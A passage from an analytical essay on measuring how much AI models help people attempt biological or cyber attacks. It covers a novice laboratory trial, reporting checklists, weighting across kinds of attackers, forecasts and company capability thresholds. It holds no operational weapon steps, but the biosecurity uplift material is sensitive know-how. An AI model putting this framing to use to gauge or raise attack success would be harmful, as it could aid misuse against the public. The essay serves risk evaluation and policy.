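They infer that a new trial could find greater uplift. That seems likely for the DNA task, but the evidence so far is about the advice, and better advice improves planning, not execution. The person still has to follow the advice, and 17 people failed even after making the right choices.

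Even if the success rate on the DNA task rose to the most optimistic figure of 32%, compared with 18% for people with only the internet, a trial of the same size would detect the difference only a little more than half the time. The effect on the core sequence would be smaller in percentage points, because participants would also have to grow the cells and produce the virus.

A new trial could better separate the effect of advice from the effect of hands-on skill by adding a third group. Like the control group, its members would have only the internet, but the researchers would tell them the correct components and method for the DNA task. If they did no better than the control group, hands-on skill would be the barrier, and better advice about those choices would not help. If they did much better, the difference would measure how much uplift an AI could provide just by getting that advice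 right. The comparison would use a random group of novices, not only the 29 who had found the answer themselves.

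## How to report uplift with its conditions

Researchers can state the conditions behind an uplift figure in a few lines beside it. The table lists nine items and fills them in for the Active Site trial, using details Hong and colleagues published.

| Item | What to state | The Active Site trial |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who took part, with what training, alone or in a team | 153 adults from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience in the main techniques, working alone for hourly pay |
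| Materials | What the researchers supplied, capped, withheld or left to participants | Supplied: a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory to choose from |
| Access | Which AI, safeguards, information, people and target | AI arm: models from three companies without safety classifiers, during sessions only. Both arms: the internet, but no posting, email or messaging |
| AI skill | Experience and training in using AI | Four hours of general training for both arms |
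| Time | Hours of work, and the period they covered | 156 hours over eight weeks |
| Comparison | What the control arm had | The internet, with AI tools blocked |
| Endpoint | What counted as success, and who judged it | All three core tasks, judged by staff who did not know participants' arms |
| Model and date | Versions, and any changes during the study | The newest models of June to August 2025, with GPT-5 added on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35 |
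| Largest effect the data do not rule out | Upper end of the 95% interval, as a difference and a ratio | A gain of 6.9 percentage points, or 2.62 times the success rate without AI |

One sentence can report uplift with its conditions. Among novices working alone for 156 hours in a fully supplied laboratory, the share who finished all three core tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower with the internet and the AI models of summer 2025 than with the internet alone (95% interval for the difference, −9.9 to 6.9).

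The last line of the table makes it harder to mistake a null result for proof of no effect. Its two limits come from separate calculations, so readers shouldn't combine them. Multiplying the internet arm's 6.6% by the ratio limit of 2.62 gives about 17%, a gain of almost 11 points, well above the limit for the difference. Both limits can hold at once only if the true success rate without AI was about 4% or lower.

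It also matters which analysis a limit comes from. In its public summary, Active Site gives completion rates of 5% and 7% and says uplift for the average novice lies between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range comes from the statistical model the team fitted to all five tasks. The completion rates alone are consistent with uplift from 0.24 to 2.62 times.

### What existing guidelines cover

Kelly and colleagues review the existing reporting standards. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the checklist for reporting medical trials, including the version of the AI and how people interacted with it. SPIRIT-AI covers the plan researchers write before a trial. Both are designed for medical settings. STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of AI on chemical and biological threats, covers benchmarks but not trials with human participants. As a result, none of the three covers a trial of AI and laboratory skills.

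Kelly and colleagues cover most of the nine items in their 33 guidelines. They ask researchers to name the population, the AI tool and the comparison in a paper's title. They also ask for reports of participants' AI literacy, the supervision and technical infrastructure, and the situations to which readers should not extend the findings. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

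Reporting the conditions in full in a paper doesn't solve the whole problem, because people quote the figures without them. Hong and colleagues say their trial meets the CONSORT 2025 requirements, and every line in the table comes from their paper. But their abstract, which many more people will read, doesn't mention the supplied laboratory, the 156 hours or the training in AI. A one- or two-sentence statement of the conditions could accompany the figure wherever it is quoted.

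### Averaging over different actors

A conditional estimate describes one kind of actor. To estimate the effect on everyone who might attempt a task, researchers can weight each kind by its share of all attempts:

overall uplift = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + …

Here u is the uplift in percentage points for each kind of actor, w is that kind's share, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose there are three kinds, with these invented success rates:

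| Actor's resources | Without AI | With AI | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5 | 6 |
| Partial | 3% | 6% | 3 | 2 |
| Full | 40% | 65% | 25 | 1.6 |

If 90% of attempts come from people without resources, 9% from people with partial resources and 1% from people with full resources, the overall uplift is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 3 + 0.01 × 25 = 0.97 points. If the shares are 80%, 15% and 5%, the uplift is 2.1 points.

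| Shares (none, partial, full) | Without AI | With AI | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 9%, 1% | 0.76% | 1.73% | 0.97 | 2.3 |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 2.53% | 4.63% | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The difference more than doubles while the ratio falls, even though the AI's effect on each kind of actor stays the same. Fully resourced actors account for about a quarter of the overall uplift when they make 1% of attempts and about 60% when they make 5%.

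The correct method is to average the success rates with and without AI separately, then divide the first average by the second. With the shares in the top row, this gives 2.3. Averaging the ratios directly would wrongly give 5.6, because people who almost never succeed would dominate the average.

No experiment can supply the weights, because nobody can count the people who might attempt an attack. Past attacks are rare, and intelligence agencies keep most of what they know secret. There are occasional clues. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. If they meant harm, the share of trained actors is above zero. But a company sees only those of its own users whom its monitoring catches,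 so we can't infer from a case like this whether the share is 1% or 20%.

Because the weights are judgments, researchers should report them beside the result, where readers can substitute their own. Researchers can also report the weight at which a decision would change. Suppose a government would act if overall uplift reached 2 points, and everyone agrees that 9% of attempts come from people with partial resources. Overall uplift then reaches 2 points when fully resourced actors make about 5.2% of attempts. Officials who think the true share is 1% and officials who think it is 3% don't need to settle their disagreement, because both estimates are below 5.2% and lead to the same decision.

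When experts estimate the overall risk directly, readers can't see how much weight they gave to different kinds of attackers. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several hypothetical levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The 1.5% estimate is conditional on what the AI can do but not on who uses it, so two experts who both gave that number may have imagined very different attackers.

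### Cyber risk models

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, write down many of these judgments for cyberattacks. They built models of nine kinds of attack, such as ransomware. Each model has four factors, and multiplying them gives the expected damage per year:

expected damage = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

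They break the chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. They place attackers on a five-level scale, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions. They estimate each factor without AI from threat reports, past cases and expert review, then consider how it would change if AI reached a given score on two hacking benchmarks.

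This is broader than the weighted average above, which assumes that AI changes people's chances of success but not who tries or how often. In the example with shares of 90%, 9% and 1%, 1,000 attempts would produce 7.6 successes without AI and 17.3 with it. If AI also led to 50% more attempts by the same mix of people, there would be 26 successes. An uplift study that recruits its participants can't measure the extra attempts.

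AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine models. Neither low-skilled nor high-skilled attackers consistently gained more. All four factors contributed to the increase, which is some evidence against reporting only the change in the chance of success.

The numbers are weak. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effects of AI for one kind of attack, in two rounds with a discussion in between, and language models playing the part of experts produced estimates at scale. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The language models mostly predicted less uplift in those quantities than the humans did. Errors can also multiply, so if four factors are each twice too high, their product is 16 times too high.

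Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but hope that publishing them will help experts pinpoint their disagreements. The models would be more useful if results from uplift studies replaced some of their guesses. RAND's cyber trial measured success at each step for people at different skill levels, which is close to the data needed for the chance-of-success factor.

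### Measuring the conditions

To learn how an input changes uplift, researchers can randomly assign both that input and access to the AI. Some inputs are cheap to vary, such as the length of a course in using AI, access to a mentor, or whether the model's safeguards are on. Varying laboratory equipment would cost far more.

As in the earlier example with laboratory equipment, detecting a change in uplift as large as the uplift itself requires about four times as many people as detecting the uplift. Kelly and colleagues give the same rule. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so a change half as large requires about 16 times as many people, or 2,400 instead of 150. Most teams could have the resources to vary only one input, and they should choose the one that differs most between their study and the actor they care about.

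Scoring each step gives more information from the same participants, but each intermediate step has to be one that everybody who finishes must have passed. Hong and colleagues set a halfway milestone and a final criterion for each task. On the virus task, 10 people in the AI arm reached the milestone and 14 met the final criterion, which the team had lowered after the trial. The two arms did nearly the same at the milestone (13.0% with AI and 13.2% without), although the AI arm was ahead at the end. For its step-by-step analysis, the team used a much easier intermediate step.

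Some combinations of inputs are too dangerous or expensive to test, such as novices gathering real materials on their own, but researchers can still set limits on the uplift. In the Active Site trial, 4 of 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (95% interval about 2% to 13%). If people can't do better with worse supplies, then novices who had the same AI and the same eight weeks but had to find their own materials would succeed at most about 13% of the time. AI could therefore add at most about 13 percentage points for them, even if it helped them greatly to find the materials.

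A second kind of limit comes from measuring two steps separately. Suppose a share m of people can get the materials, and a share s would succeed at the bench if they had the materials. The share who can do both is at most the smaller of m and s, and at least m + s − 1, or zero if that is negative. The table uses the earlier three-step example, in which AI raises m from 10% to 20% and s from 15% to 45%.

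| Assumption | Without AI | With AI | Uplift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 10% | 0% to 20% | −10 to 20 |
| People who can get materials are at least as good at the bench as others | 1.5% to 10% | 9% to 20% | −1 to 18.5 |
| The two abilities are unrelated | 1.5% | 9% | 7.5 |

The ranges are wide because separate measurements do not show whether the same people succeed at both steps. The single figure of 7.5 points looks more precise only because it relies on the assumption in the left-hand column. Adding the mock-catalog exercise described earlier to a laboratory trial would replace the assumption with data.

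### Forecasts recorded before the results

While the Active Site trial was under way, its organizers asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions. Before anyone knew the results, Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows each group's median forecasts for completing the core sequence, with the difference and ratio calculated from those medians.

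| Group | Without AI | With AI | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off, though the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

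The trial contradicts all three differences that forecasters expected, which are above its upper limit of 6.9 percentage points, but leaves open all three expected ratios, which are within its interval. Much of the forecasters' error was in predicting how many novices would succeed without AI. A lower starting rate shrinks the difference even if AI multiplies success by the same factor.

Without recorded forecasts, people could claim afterwards that they had expected the result. The forecasts also show which belief was wrong. Luca Righetti writes in the post for METR that how well novices perform without AI had been a major point of disagreement, and that the trial now provides a baseline.

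Forecasters can also say in advance what a result would mean. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%. They then asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median rose to 0.7%, so forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in the laboratory with a little more than twice the risk. This conversion also depends on the weights forecasters gave different actors, but they made it before there was a new result to dispute.

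After learning the real result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. These changes seem a reasonable response to a trial with so little statistical power. The estimates also moved closer together, but respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, so the trial may not be the only cause.

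### The actors in company thresholds

AI companies set capability thresholds that require stronger safeguards, and each threshold assumes a particular kind of actor. An early Anthropic threshold applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon and use it. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the company added a threshold in March 2025 for help to "moderately resourced state programs". In May 2026 it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Its current lower threshold still concerns people with basic technical training and known weapons, and the higher one concerns well-funded teams that lack rare specialists.

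OpenAI's April 2025 framework used a similar actor for its "High" level in biology, a novice with a basic relevant technical background, and measured the AI's help against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework described actors with low to medium resources.

| Threshold | Nearest study | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower: basic technical training | Active Site trial | Researchers supplied the laboratory, and the tasks were harmless and separate |
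| Anthropic, higher: a well-funded team | Anthropic's exercises with biologists | Every participant had the model, and they only wrote plans |
| OpenAI, "High": novices, compared with 2021 tools | Active Site trial | As above, though blocking AI brings the control arm close to 2021 |
| Google DeepMind: low to medium resources | Amazon's planning study, with a $7,500 budget | Nobody carried out the plans |

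The Active Site trial comes closest to the novice thresholds. Most of its 153 participants were science or engineering students, but only 22 already had a bachelor's or master's degree, 15 in the AI arm and seven in the internet arm. If education helped, this chance imbalance favored the AI arm.

The larger problem is the age of the trial's models. A company deciding about a model released in December 2026 can't rely on a null result for models from summer 2025, and nobody has published a repeat of the trial with newer ones. Even a repeat would leave out the parts of the lower threshold that concern obtaining materials and using a weapon. Researchers can study how people obtain materials by using harmless stand-ins, but assessments of weapon use will probably always depend on judgment.

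Well-funded teams have no good match. Righetti expects trials with such teams to be substantially harder to run, because expert teams are difficult to recruit, success at new research is difficult to define, and the work requires closer oversight.

Thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, its ninth version since 2023 and its fifth in five months. A company that compares an uplift figure with a threshold should therefore give the policy version as well as the model version.

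### Too many combinations

No one could measure uplift under every condition. Four inputs at three levels each make 81 combinations, and a trial of 150 people for each would take more than 12,000 participants. The models would be obsolete long before the last trial ended.

The nine-line statement describes a study that researchers have already run, so reporting the conditions takes only the time needed to write it. New trials are necessary only where a decision depends on an untested combination, and the thresholds already narrow these combinations to a few kinds of actor.

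Righetti argues that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another AI model is straightforward once the participants are there. That is true if participants can choose among the models, as they could in the Active Site trial, but measuring each model separately takes another arm and more people. Righetti proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year to check whether benchmarks still predict what people can do, and using the benchmarks for models released in between. This would work better if every trial used some of the same tasks and conditions, so that differences in materials or time could not explain a change in uplift.

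### Small samples

Many company studies have ten or fewer people per group, and a long list of conditions could make such a study look more rigorous than it is. The last line of the statement guards against this. In the Los Alamos pilot, three of five people with AI and one of five without it succeeded on the first attempt. By the method Hong and colleagues used, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −16 to 73 percentage points. Readers who see that the data are compatible with a gain of up to 73 points won't be reassured by the study, whatever its conclusion.

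Small studies that do find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, because only an unusually large estimate can reach significance. Kelly and colleagues note that effects in replications of social and behavioral science studies are typically less than half as large as in the originals.

Combining small studies helps only if they measured the same thing. Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to report consistent measures and to share data on individual participants so that others can pool them. Readers need to know each study's conditions to judge which studies can be pooled. If one trial supplied the materials and another did not, pooling them would produce a more precise average of two different quantities.

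### Secrecy

Paskov and colleagues attribute the gaps in published uplift studies partly to security concerns and company confidentiality. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of where novices failed and what helped them overcome those failures could be useful to an attacker.

But most of the nine items would not help an attacker. It is hard to see how anyone could misuse the fact that participants had 16 hours, four hours of training and an ordinary search engine. Researchers can say that they supplied the materials without listing them, and can describe a sensitive endpoint in general terms, such as "a complete written protocol for a difficult virology procedure". Commercial secrecy is an even weaker reason to omit items, since the date and version of a released model are usually public.

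When researchers must withhold something, an outsider can check it for the public. Kelly and colleagues treat independent verification as a stronger form of transparency than disclosure alone. Anthropic's current policy already provides for redacted risk reports and external reviewers. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, has had the power to approve the selection of those reviewers. Such reviewers could confirm that a summary of the conditions matches the full study. Contracts can also secure researchers' right to publish, as one expert told Paskov and colleagues, who caution that getting such terms can depend on the researchers' bargaining power.

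### Decision-makers who want one number

Officials and executives have to make yes-or-no decisions, and Righetti acknowledges that the caveats of real studies are hard to reconcile with this. A table of conditional estimates could give them an excuse to pick whichever row they like.

Often, though, only one row is relevant. A company checking whether a model has crossed its threshold for novices needs the estimate for novices, not an average that includes insiders and funded groups. A weighted average is appropriate for questions about total risk, such as how much a government should spend on defenses, provided the weights are reported with it.

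Which number to use from the row depends on whether a company can correct the mistake if that number is wrong. Righetti's plan for periodic trials assumes that a company can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. In that case, the best estimate may be a reasonable guide. A company can't take back published weights, so for an open-weight model the safer figure is the largest effect the data do not rule out. For the Active Site trial, that means planning for a gain of 6.9 points among novices in a well-equipped laboratory, although the best estimate is a small loss.
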